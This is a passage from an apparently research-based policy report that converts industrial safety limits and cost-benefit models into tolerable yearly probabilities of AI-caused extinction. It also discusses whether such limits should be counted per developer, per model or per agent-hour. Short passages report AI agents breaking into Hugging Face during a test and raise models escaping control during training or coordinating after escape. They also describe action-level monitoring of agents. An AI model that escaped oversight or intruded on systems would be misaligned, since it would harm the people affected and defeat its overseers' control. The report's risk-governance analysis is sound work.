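When $\gamma$ is 2, even infinite consumption would justify at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction, because in Jones's units an average American's utility is now 6 and the maximum is 7. Accounting for ordinary growth, which would eventually bring people closer to the maximum anyway, halves this limit to 7.1%. When $\gamma$ is 1 or below, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, a result Jones finds unappealing.

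Longer lives raise the tolerable risk further because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, don't lose their value as people get richer. Suppose AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In the model, the discount rate on future welfare then falls from 2% to 1.5% a year. This increases total welfare by a third even if consumption does not change, and a 25% risk of extinction would cancel the gain (calculated here). When Jones uses a lower discount rate, the tolerable risk with longer lives rises above 90%.

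That result depends on how one values additional people. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths mean a larger population. He also describes a world with a fixed number of births, in which doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%, but the population doubles there too. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* changes how the planner values population size and gets tolerable risks between 8% and 52%. Someone who cares about lengthening existing lives, but not about adding people, has less reason to accept the high figures.

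Even the lowest figure in the table, 1.9%, is high by regulatory standards. Spread over 70 years, it is about 1 in 3,650 a year (calculated here), almost three times HSE's limit for the public. Jones warns that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people instinctively treat the two differently, which he says could lead to lower limits.

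In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) question whether there is usually a trade-off between growth and survival. If the danger each year depends on which technologies exist, faster progress shortens the time a society spends at dangerous stages, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. A yearly limit on risk could then backfire by keeping a society in a moderately dangerous state for centuries. But their argument is about speeding up technology in general, and it is weaker if the danger comes from developing each new technology. If each one carries a fixed chance of catastrophe, developing it sooner does not reduce the total risk, but never developing it would.

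### How much to spend on safety

Even if a risk is worth taking, it can be worth paying to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, in which the United States gave up about 4% of a year's economic output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

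In his main scenario, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction within ten years. Safety spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would achieve half of the possible reduction. With a life valued at $10 million, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This gives no weight to future generations. If society gives modest weight to one future generation as large as the present one, optimal spending rises to 29.5% of output.

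The inputs are guesses, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. For the United States, 1% of output is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

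The model also implies a level of risk below which further spending is not worthwhile, somewhat like HSE's broadly acceptable level. Jones's approximation puts this level at about 0.33% over the decade in the main scenario, or about 1 in 3,000 a year (calculated here). The level would fall if researchers found cheaper ways to reduce the risk, so it reflects the cost of safety as much as people's tolerance for danger.

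Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion without a model of growth. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of 9 billion. If Americans died at the same rate, the package would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points and save 181,500 American lives on average:

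$$0.00055 \times 330{,}000{,}000 = 181{,}500$$

At $7 million each, the lowest value in DOT's range at the time, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Even if all the benefits came at the end of the decade and the government discounted them at 7% a year, they would be worth $646 billion today, well above the cost. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans already alive. With DOT's current value, the discounted total would be about $1.3 trillion (calculated here).

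The weak point is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that reflects our uncertainty about our own, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and their own best estimate is 0.5 points. On their cautious assumptions, the package would break even with a reduction of about 0.06 points (calculated here), so it would still be worth funding if they are somewhat too optimistic, but not if the measures barely work. Spending on AI is also a small part of the package's cost, at up to $10 billion.

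They don't want governments to count future people the way Kent does. If the loss of all future generations counted as overwhelming, a government would have to impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept this. They would rather count what living people are willing to pay for the sake of later generations. At $5 a year per American, this would justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough to build extensive refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could start to rebuild.

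### Can the method cover extinction?

EPA says that its rules typically change a person's annual risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000, and that the value of a statistical life does not measure what anyone would pay to avoid certain death. DOT's value multiplied by 8 billion people is about $114 quadrillion, more than 3,600 times the yearly output of the United States, so nobody could pay it. A defender of the formula can reply that it uses only a small fraction of that sum. An extinction probability of 1 in 114,000 a year puts each person's risk well within EPA's usual range.

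That reply doesn't work for Jones's risks of several per cent, which are far outside the range. But Jones does more than multiply the usual value by a larger probability. His utility function allows for the possibility that no amount of money is enough. When $\gamma$ is 2, for example, even infinite consumption can't justify a risk above 7.1%. The function is still an assumption, though, and he fits it to a value that economists measured from small risks.

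The objection that everyone would die together is harder to answer. A worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay expects his children to outlive him, so his wage doesn't measure what he would want in return for risking their lives too. EPA notes that many people will pay more for a reduction in risk that also protects others. A higher value of a statistical life could account for this, and would lower the limit in proportion. If people would pay ten times as much to avoid dying along with everyone else, the limit would fall to about 1 in 1.1 million a year (calculated here), but none of the values above measures that preference.

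Another problem is that the people who bear the risk may not receive the benefit. A policy passes EPA's test if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do. For AI, the winners would have to pay in advance, since nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction. A defender of the method could propose, for example, taxing AI companies and paying everyone $125 a year. Without such a payment, the method would let some people profit from a danger to everybody else. HSE's separate limit for members of the public helps to prevent this.

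A company acting on its own incentives would accept a much higher risk. Suppose an AI developer has 5,000 employees and counts only their lives, at DOT's value. A profit of $1 billion a year would then justify a 1.4% yearly chance of extinction (calculated here). Jones describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company continues because the others will anyway. A regulator therefore has to make the calculation on behalf of everyone.

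Under ALARP, a developer whose risk was below the break-even probability would still have to reduce it further unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Lowering the yearly probability of extinction by 1 in a billion is worth about $114 million at DOT's value of a statistical life. With ONR's starting factor of ten for gross disproportion, the developer would have to adopt any measure that achieved this reduction for less than about $1.1 billion a year (calculated here).

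Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can accept most of this, because they can apply the same method to each safety measure as well as to AI as a whole. Jones, in his work on spending, and Shulman and Thornley, in their proposed package, both consider whether a further reduction in risk is worth its price. They would stop when another dollar of spending yields less than a dollar's worth of safety, whereas ALARP usually requires more. HSE's tolerable limit is also fixed, while the break-even probability rises whenever someone can credibly promise a larger benefit.

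## What the limit is counted per: year, model, developer, hour or person

Every limit in the preceding sections has a denominator. The NRC allows a risk of accidental death of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ a year for each nuclear plant, and the aviation target allows $10^{-9}$ an hour for each way an aircraft can fail catastrophically. AI has no agreed counterpart to the plant or the flight hour. Depending on which unit is chosen, the NRC's limit could allow a total annual extinction risk of 1 in 2 million or 1 in 67.

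| Limit | Counted per | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| EPA's cancer benchmarks | person, lifetime and kind of source | each person, over 70 years of living with AI |
| NRC's health objectives | plant and year | each developer |
| Aviation target | failure condition and flight hour | each route to extinction, for each hour an AI system runs |
| HSE's limit for the public | person and year | each person, in each year |
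| HSE's criterion for 50 or more deaths | major industrial activity and year | everything one developer does |
| Compton's three in a million | project | the whole effort to build advanced AI |

Proposals for AI don't always make the unit clear. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of a 10% limit on the yearly chance that "an LLM enables an actor to damage critical infrastructure" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind most chatbots). If the limit covers all models together, the chance of damage in a year is at most 10%, but if it covers each model separately, 50 independent models at the limit would make damage 99.5% likely (calculated here). The limit presumably covers all models together, because the framework defines a risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems, but someone who read only the example could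 easily think it applied to each model.

### Why a regulator can count each plant separately

A limit on each nuclear plant also protects each neighbour, because few people live near more than one. If each plant kills a given neighbour with probability $q$ a year, and she lives near $k$ of the world's $m$ plants, her total risk is

$$1 - (1 - q)^{k} \approx kq$$

The formula does not contain $m$, so another hundred plants elsewhere would not change her risk. For extinction, $k$ equals $m$, so each new source adds to every person's risk. A limit on each source therefore no longer limits anyone's total risk.

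### One limit, several units

The table applies the NRC's limit of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ a year to different units and shows the total for each. The numbers of developers and models are assumptions, and the totals are this report's own calculations.

| What receives the allowance | How many | Total extinction risk a year | Total over 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI together | 1 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ (1 in 2 million) | 1 in 29,000 |
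| Each developer | 10 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ (1 in 200,000) | 1 in 2,900 |
| Each new model | 50 a year | $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ (1 in 40,000) | 1 in 570 |
| Each of three stages in a model's development | 150 a year | $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$ (1 in 13,000) | 1 in 190 |
| Each AI agent running all year | 30,000 | 0.015 (1 in 67) | 65% |
| Each person on Earth | 8 billion | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ (1 in 2 million) | 1 in 29,000 |

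The figure in the last row does not grow with the number of people because they all share the same risk. If AI may expose each person to a risk of no more than $5 \times 10^{-7}$ a year, then the annual probability of extinction from all AI may also be no more than $5 \times 10^{-7}$, provided that the limit per person covers every developer at once.

Counting by developer follows the NRC's rule most literally, since a developer, like a plant's operator, is an organisation that a regulator can inspect and punish. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks for advanced AI by October 2025. If each had its own allowance, the total would be $6.5 \times 10^{-6}$ a year, or 1 in 154,000 (calculated here), excluding developers that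 had not published a framework. A company could also double its allowance by splitting into two developers.

A model is an even less stable unit. Developers decide whether an update is a new model or a new version of an old one, so a limit per model would give them a reason to sell many models under separate names. The table also counts each model's allowance only in the year the model appears. If models stay in use for two years and receive the allowance in each, 100 of them are active at a time and the total doubles to 1 in 20,000 a year (calculated here). The total may also leave out some risk, since Williams and colleagues cite research showing that people can combine two models to do more harm than either could alone.

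### Training runs, releases and steps in capability

Some of the danger may come from particular decisions rather than continuous operation. Koessler and colleagues write that the risks could largely stem from a few choices by developers, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. In their example, a company that deploys one system accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon. That is a risk per release, so converting it to a yearly risk requires knowing the number of releases per year.

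Companies already organise their safety checks this way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. The company first trains and tests a model in isolation (research), then lets employees use it (internal deployment), then releases it to the public (external deployment). A model must pass a safety review before it advances. These reviews don't use a numerical limit on the probability of extinction, but if a regulator added one to each stage, 50 models would receive 150 allowances a year, as in the table.

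A limit that covers only releases would miss anything that happens earlier, such as a model escaping during training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI has since changed its research systems and now tries to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

The limit could also be counted per step in capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in late 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. Counting per step fits the worry that each new level brings dangers nobody has met before. It is also harder to manipulate than counting per model, because renaming a model does not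 change what it can do.

The steps are hard to measure. OpenAI suggests basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A limit per step also doesn't cap the yearly total, so the permitted risk would rise fastest when AI was improving fastest. If each step may carry a risk of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, ten companies that each take four steps a year have a total of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and twice that if they take eight (calculated here).

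### Hours of an agent's operation

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking its own actions, such as running code. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic published the number in September with its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes regular public figures on how companies use and oversee their agents.

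If each of these agents were an aircraft that just met the limit of $10^{-9}$ an hour for one failure condition, and that failure were extinction, the expected number of catastrophes a year would be

$$30{,}000 \times 8{,}760 \times 10^{-9} \approx 0.26$$

The chance of at least one within ten years would be

$$1 - e^{-0.26 \times 10} \approx 0.93$$

or about 93% (both calculated here). The calculation covers one platform at one company and leaves out every agent that customers run. It shows what the aviation limit would permit, and is not an estimate of how dangerous Anthropic's agents are.

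The same limit works for aircraft because a crash kills only the people on board and perhaps some on the ground. If airlines double their flights, they can expect twice as many crashes, but they also carry about twice as many passengers, so each passenger's risk per hour of flight stays the same. A passenger who wants less risk can fly less. Extinction caused by any one agent would kill everyone, so doubling the number of agents doubles each person's risk, and people can't avoid that risk by not using agents themselves.

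A regulator can also treat crashes as a rate because they can happen repeatedly. If 2.6 crashes are expected in ten years, there might be one or four, and investigators could compare the count with the target. Extinction can happen only once, so an expected 2.6 extinctions would mean only that extinction is very likely.

The sum also assumes that the agents fail independently. Aircraft largely do, although a design fault can affect a whole fleet. Agents that run on the same model share its flaws, and in the extreme case they would all fail in the same hour or not at all. Thirty thousand agents would then be no more dangerous than one, and the yearly probability would be 1 in 114,000, compared with about 23% if they fail independently (both calculated here). The same limit per agent-hour therefore allows yearly risks that differ by a factor of more than 26,000, depending on how correlated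 the failures are, which the limit doesn't specify.

One could start from the total and work backwards. To keep all 30,000 agents within $5 \times 10^{-7}$ a year, the limit would have to be

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{-7}}{30{,}000 \times 8{,}760} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{-15}$$

for each hour of each agent's operation (calculated here), and it would have to fall whenever the company added agents. A faster agent also does more in an hour. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about 45 for each agent-hour (calculated here). A company whose agents worked twice as fast could do the same work in half the hours and use up half as much of its allowance, though the agents would have had just as many chances to do harm.

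Hours and actions are better units for lesser failures. Anthropic's monitoring system checks each action before an agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of those August decisions, or roughly 21,000 in the month (calculated here). A regulator could set a limit on blocked or harmful actions and check it against real counts, as aviation authorities do with incidents. Such a limit would serve the same purpose as the core damage target for reactors, but, as with a limit on escapes, nobody knows what fraction of the failures would end in extinction.

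### How a yearly risk adds up

If the yearly probability of extinction stays at $p$, the chance of extinction within $T$ years is $1 - (1-p)^{T}$, which approaches certainty as $T$ grows and reaches 50% after about $0.69/p$ years. If the limit is 1 in 2 million a year in total, reaching 50% takes 1.4 million years. If each of 50 new models a year is allowed 1 in 2 million, it takes 28,000 years, and if each of 30,000 agents is allowed that much a year, it takes 46 years (calculated here).

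Even 1.4 million years is short compared with the billion years that Kent used in counting future lives. Anyone who cares about humanity's long-term survival therefore needs the limit to fall over time. Suppose the limit starts at $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and declines steadily so that it halves every ten years. The yearly risks then add up to

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{-7}}{1 - 2^{-1/10}} \approx 7.5 \times 10^{-6}$$

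or about 1 in 134,000 for all future time (calculated here). A fixed limit passes that total after 15 years. A falling limit seems reasonable for a technology whose makers expect to understand it better each year, but it would be hard to meet if AI systems became more capable faster than their makers learned to control them.

If the danger comes in a burst instead, during a transition to systems far more capable than humans, a society might prefer to limit the total. The lifetime allowance that corresponds to $5 \times 10^{-7}$ a year is

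$$70 \times 5 \times 10^{-7} = 3.5 \times 10^{-5}$$

or about 1 in 29,000. If the transition takes five years, and the society spends the whole allowance on it, the risk may be $7 \times 10^{-6}$ in each of those years, 14 times the ordinary yearly limit (calculated here).

ICH's higher daily limits for short drug treatments are a precedent. They make sense if cancer risk depends on the total dose, because the same patient bears the higher risk now and the lower risk later. But a society includes people of different ages, who don't all live through both periods. A woman who is 75 when a five-year transition starts and dies when it ends bears the full 1 in 29,000 risk without reaching the safe decades meant to offset it, while a child born after the transition bears none of that risk. Under the yearly limit, the woman's risk over the same five years would have been 1 in 400,000 (calculated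 here).

A lifetime allowance is also easy to exceed. A developer that uses all of it in five years is promising that AI will be almost perfectly safe for the next 65, and nobody can hold a company to that promise. If another transition came every ten years, each with its own allowance, the lifetime total would be seven times higher, about 1 in 4,100 (calculated here). A limit on the transition is defensible only if it applies once, covers all developers together, and cannot be claimed again by a later project.

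### Sharing a total among developers

A limit on all AI together still has to reach the individual companies, since nobody can inspect or fine "all AI". The British aviation authority solved a similar problem for Concorde by dividing a total among a hundred assumed failure conditions. For AI, let $P$ be the total and $s_1$ to $s_m$ the shares of the $m$ developers. The rule is

$$s_0 + s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_m \le P$$

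where $s_0$ is a reserve. With ten developers, a total of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and no reserve, each may impose a risk of $5 \times 10^{-8}$ a year, or 1 in 20 million. If the regulator reserves half, each share is 1 in 40 million (both calculated here).

The sum is safe even when the developers' systems fail together, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The reserve is for disasters that no single developer causes. Williams and colleagues warn that if several dangerous models escaped, they might exchange code and strategies and become harder to control than any of them alone. The reserve would also cover new companies and developers the regulator doesn't know about.

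Dividing the total equally among companies is simple but arbitrary, as it was for aircraft. A company with one modest model would get the same share as the largest laboratory. Shares proportional to computing power would match the likely danger more closely, but would reward companies for buying more computing power. A regulator could also let companies trade their shares. This would keep the total fixed and give companies a reason to reduce their own risk, so they could sell the share they no longer needed. All of these schemes need an estimate of each company's risk, and a claim of 1 in 20 million is ten times harder to establish than one of 1 in 2 million.

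If one developer ignores the limit and imposes a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, that is 2,000 times the total allowed for all developers. This leaves no allowance for the others, so under a strict reading all the careful developers would have to stop. But if there were nine of them, each imposing a risk of 1 in 20 million a year, stopping them would lower the overall risk by less than 0.05 per cent (calculated here), and they could reasonably question the benefit.

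### Absolute and marginal risk

*Absolute risk* is the total amount of risk, and *marginal risk* is the difference between that total and some baseline. Williams and colleagues describe several baselines that people use for AI, including what humans can do without it, the models available in some earlier year, a company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They consider marginal risk sensible in general and easier to measure, because catastrophes are too rare to give good evidence about absolute risk, but they criticize using a competitor's model as the baseline.

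At least six of the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025 explicitly or implicitly compared the risk with a model to the risk without it. Meta's went furthest, counting a model as "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". Microsoft and Amazon considered how much a model added to tools already available. Google DeepMind said it might relax its security if other public models were equally capable and less secure. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the ground that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. The company promised that it would also press the US government to act on the overall risk if this happened. Its original 2023 policy had allowed it to lower safeguards in this way only in an "extreme emergency",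 and it rewrote the policy again in February 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* has a section on marginal risk, to which OpenAI attached more conditions than the other companies did. If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI would first confirm that this had happened and announce any change to its own requirements. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. These terms may not last, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

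The companies are right that if a terrorist can already get everything he needs from a rival's model, a company that refuses to help him may lose money without making anyone safer. But the argument is flawed when every company uses it. Suppose two companies release models that are equally useful for designing a pathogen, and that terrorists need only one of them to create an extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. If either company withdrew its model, the risk would still be 1 in 1,000. Each company's marginal risk is zero, so each passes any marginal limit, although the risk they create together is 2,000 times the NRC's number (calculated here).

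The same problem arises in law. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends his career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway because of the other mines. Some courts would still hold every owner liable.

For loss of control, the argument from marginal risk is weaker still, because one company's dangerous model is no substitute for another's. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is

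$$1 - 0.99^{2} = 1.99\%$$

so the second company has almost doubled the risk. Even for misuse, the argument requires that the terrorist knows about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely.

A company would also have to know how capable its rival's model is and how good the rival's safeguards are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had passed the relevant threshold, and it was unlikely to be more certain about a rival's model.

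Small increases can also accumulate without any company breaking its rule. Suppose the rule lets each new model add $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to the existing yearly risk, and 50 models that each add the full amount are released every year and stay in use. After ten years, they will have added $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ to the yearly risk, or 1 in 4,000 (calculated here). Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster version, in which one careless company lowers its safeguards and the others follow to stay competitive. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival would keep it from becoming the least careful developer, but it would not stop the least careful one from getting worse.

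Other industries use marginal risk differently. Under a European principle for transport systems, known by its French initials GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. The baseline is a railway whose safety the public already accepts, which isn't true of a rival's dangerous AI model. Williams and colleagues remark that it's hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has killed more people.

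The NRC's 0.1% is a limit on marginal risk, since it restricts what a plant adds to the risks its neighbours already face. Other reactors add little to that baseline, unlike other AI developers. For AI, the equivalent is to measure the risk that all developers together add to a world without advanced AI. The marginal risk of AI as a whole then equals the total in the first row of the table, and no company can lower its own figure by counting a rival's risk as part of the baseline.

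### Units that can be defended for extinction

The best unit is all AI combined, per year, because everyone bears the total risk from all developers and extinction is equally final whichever developer causes it. This is stricter than the NRC's rule as written, which sets a separate limit for each plant. But the NRC wanted people near a plant to have no special concern about it, and a separate limit for each developer would not give anyone that assurance if there were 50 developers.

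The NRC's objective limits the risk to one person, not the number of accidents. So the fact that society tolerates 400 reactors, each with its own allowance, doesn't show that it has accepted a higher total risk than the limit for a single plant suggests.

A limit on the total risk over the whole transition to advanced AI is also defensible, and it suits a short period of high risk better than a yearly limit does. It should accompany the yearly limit rather than replace it, because on its own it would allow society to take all the risk at once, and some people would bear that risk without living to enjoy the safer years that follow.

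Each developer, training run, release and step in capability involves a decision that a regulator could block. That makes them good points for checking whether a limit is being met, but it is a poor idea to give each one a new limit of its own. Giving each developer a share of a total limit is defensible because the shares can't add up to more than the total, however many developers there are. The same holds if a developer divides its share among the models it plans to train that year.

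All of this assumes that one body can set the total. A national regulator can give shares only to the companies under its authority, but its citizens also bear the risk from companies outside it. It could reserve part of the total for foreign developers, but it could not make them stay within that share. The OpenAI proposal for common standards was meant partly to keep careful companies from being at a competitive disadvantage. According to InfoCom, it left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments might have.

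## Individual against societal limits: where the orders of magnitude come from

The limits derived so far range from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 64 sextillion a year, without counting future generations. Most of this spread comes from how the safety rules are converted into limits on extinction. Regulators in different industries disagree much less than this, and some use the same numbers over different periods.

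### The limits side by side

Each figure in the table is the highest tolerable yearly probability of extinction, and a dash means there is no derived value. The expected-deaths figures assume 10,000 people living near EPA's plant, 1,000 people within a mile of an American reactor and 100,000 within ten miles. The aviation rows assume a passenger who flies 10 hours a year, and one aircraft that flies all year with 150 people aboard.

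| Source rule | Individual reading | Event reading | Expected-deaths reading | Line extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA and EPA, 1 in a million per lifetime | $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | – | – | – |
| ICH, 1 in 100,000 per lifetime | $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | – | – | – |
| EPA, 1 in 10,000 per lifetime | $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | – | $1.8 \times 10^{-12}$ | – |
| NRC, accidental death | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | – | $6 \times 10^{-14}$ | – |
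| NRC, cancer | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | – | $2.5 \times 10^{-11}$ | – |
| NRC, core damage | – | $10^{-4}$ | – | – |
| ONR, upper figures | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $1.25 \times 10^{-13}$ | – |
| Aviation, one failure condition | $10^{-8}$ | $8.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-13}$ | – |
| Aviation, a hundred failure conditions | $10^{-6}$ | $8.8 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-11}$ | – |
| HSE, upper limits | $10^{-4}$ | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $9.4 \times 10^{-12}$ | $1.25 \times 10^{-12}$ |
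| HSE, broadly acceptable level | $10^{-6}$ | – | – | – |
| Hong Kong | $10^{-5}$ | – | – | $1.25 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Old Dutch guideline, slope -2 | – | – | – | $1.6 \times 10^{-23}$ |
| British radioactive waste policy, lower figure | $10^{-6}$ | – | $6 \times 10^{-16}$ | – |
| Cost-benefit analysis, $1 trillion a year | $8.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | – | – | – |

The cost-benefit figure is in the individual column because population cancels out of that calculation too. Compton, Russell and others named limits for extinction directly, so those limits need no conversion.

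### Separating the causes

The limits in the individual column span about four orders of magnitude, and those in the expected-deaths column span between four and five. Within a row, switching from the individual reading to the expected-deaths reading, or to a line with a slope of -1, lowers the limit by five to nine orders of magnitude. So the choice of reading usually affects the limit more than the choice of industry does.

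Even the four orders of magnitude in the individual column have little to do with industry. HSE and EPA both use 1 in 10,000 as an upper level and 1 in a million as a lower one, but HSE counts the risk per year and EPA per lifetime, which makes a factor of 70. The gap between the upper and lower levels makes another factor of 100. Together they give a factor of 7,000, which is the full ratio between HSE's upper level of $10^{-4}$ per year and EPA's lower level of $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ per year (calculated here). The strictest aviation figure is also low because of its unit, which covers only one of a hundred ways an aircraft can fail.

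If one compares only the lower yearly levels, HSE, the NRC's objective for accidental death and the waste policy agree to within a factor of two. They are not fully independent, because regulators read one another's documents. The range itself is an old one. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis, recommended that nuclear power should expose each person to a risk of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year and aim for 1 in 100 million, according to Khlaaf and Myers West. These are the two ends of the individual column. (The passage they quote also gives the target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, which would be 1 in 10 million.)

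As with the carcinogens, reading a limit as a cap on expected deaths rather than on each person's risk makes it stricter by a factor of 8 billion divided by the number of people who bear the full permitted risk.

| Source | People exposed | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste site, as Kent read the policy | 5 | 1.6 billion | 9.2 |
| American reactor, within a mile | 1,000 | 8 million | 6.9 |
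| EPA's plant | 10,000 | 800,000 | 5.9 |
| American reactor, within ten miles | 100,000 | 80,000 | 4.9 |
| Carcinogen that reached all Americans in the 1980s | 230 million | 35 | 1.5 |
| All airlines together | 1.28 billion | 6 | 0.8 |

(The factors were calculated here. The airline row converts the world's passenger-hours into people who each fly 10 hours a year.)

The gap is small in the last two rows because those risks already reach a large part of humanity. The expected-deaths reading is extremely strict only when it is derived from a rule for a small group.

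A slope of -2 lowers the limit by about ten more orders of magnitude. The Dutch and Hong Kong lines allow the same frequency for accidents with one or more deaths, so at extinction they differ by a factor of exactly 8 billion. HSE's individual limit and the Dutch line differ by almost 19 orders of magnitude. About eight come from moving to HSE's own F-N line, ten from steepening the slope, and one from the Dutch choosing a lower starting frequency than HSE's inspectors did (calculated here).

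### When everyone bears the risk

Extinction would kill everyone, so an AI system meets an individual limit either for everyone or for no one, and everyone is equally protected. This equal protection is the main attraction of the individual reading.

Individual limits exist largely to prevent an unfair distribution of risk. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016), a review of research on large accidents, explains that they promote equity by capping the risk any one person must bear. Everyone already bears the same extinction risk, so an individual limit on it can't serve that purpose. Regulators also often meant these limits, such as EPA's 1 in 10,000, only for the few people living beside a plant.

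The expected-deaths reading has a different weakness, since rules for small groups, such as the waste policy, rarely show that the regulator meant to limit total deaths. The best precedents are therefore rules for risks that already reach very many people, because both readings of such rules give nearly the same limit. American agencies never acted on lifetime cancer risks below 1 in a million, even when the exposure covered the whole country, which implies an annual limit between $4.1 \times 10^{-10}$ and $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$. The aviation target for all airlines implies one between $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. These limits span a much narrower range than those in the table. However, air passengers choose their risk, and neither rule was written for deaths that all happen at once.

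Khlaaf and Myers West object to relying on societal risk on political grounds. They cite Starr's observation that autocratic and military organisations give it too much weight to preserve the regime, whereas democracies use both individual and societal risk. They worry about a state that accepts harm to individuals for a collective purpose. For extinction, the societal measure gives the stricter limit, so a government that applied both would not be sacrificing any individual to the group.

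Rheinberger and Treich give two examples that point in different directions on whether it is worse for people to die together than apart. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can split up among four aircraft, one of which is defective. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they split up, but if they fly together, there will almost certainly be no bereaved survivors. By contrast, the American president and vice-president travel separately so that one is left to govern if the other dies. Extinction would leave nobody to grieve, like the family's crash, and nobody to carry on, like the loss of both leaders.

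### Keeney's conflict between equity and avoiding catastrophes

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that a preference for sharing risk equally conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes. A case with two people shows how. Suppose that one death is expected on average. Either one person bears all the risk and dies for certain, or each has an independent 50% chance of dying. The equal split seems fairer, but it carries a 25% chance that both die. Let $u(n)$ be the value society places on an outcome with $n$ deaths. Preferring the equal split means

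$$\tfrac{1}{4}u(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(1) + \tfrac{1}{4}u(2) > u(1)$$

which simplifies to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}u(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(2) > u(1)$$

A society with this preference would rather toss a coin between no deaths and two deaths than accept one death for certain. *Catastrophe aversion* is the opposite preference, for less spread-out outcomes when the expected number of deaths is the same. Keeney also found that limiting expected deaths does not promote equity; in this example, both options have an expected death toll of 1.

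Lichtenstein and colleagues, whom Rheinberger and Treich quote, concluded that society can achieve "only one of the apparently laudable but inconsistent goals" of equity, few deaths and no catastrophes. This report's own calculation applies the example to a world of 8 billion people and shows what would violate each rule.

| What happens | Highest individual risk | Expected deaths | Chance that everyone dies |
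|---|---|---|---|
| A known person dies | 1 | 1 | 0 |
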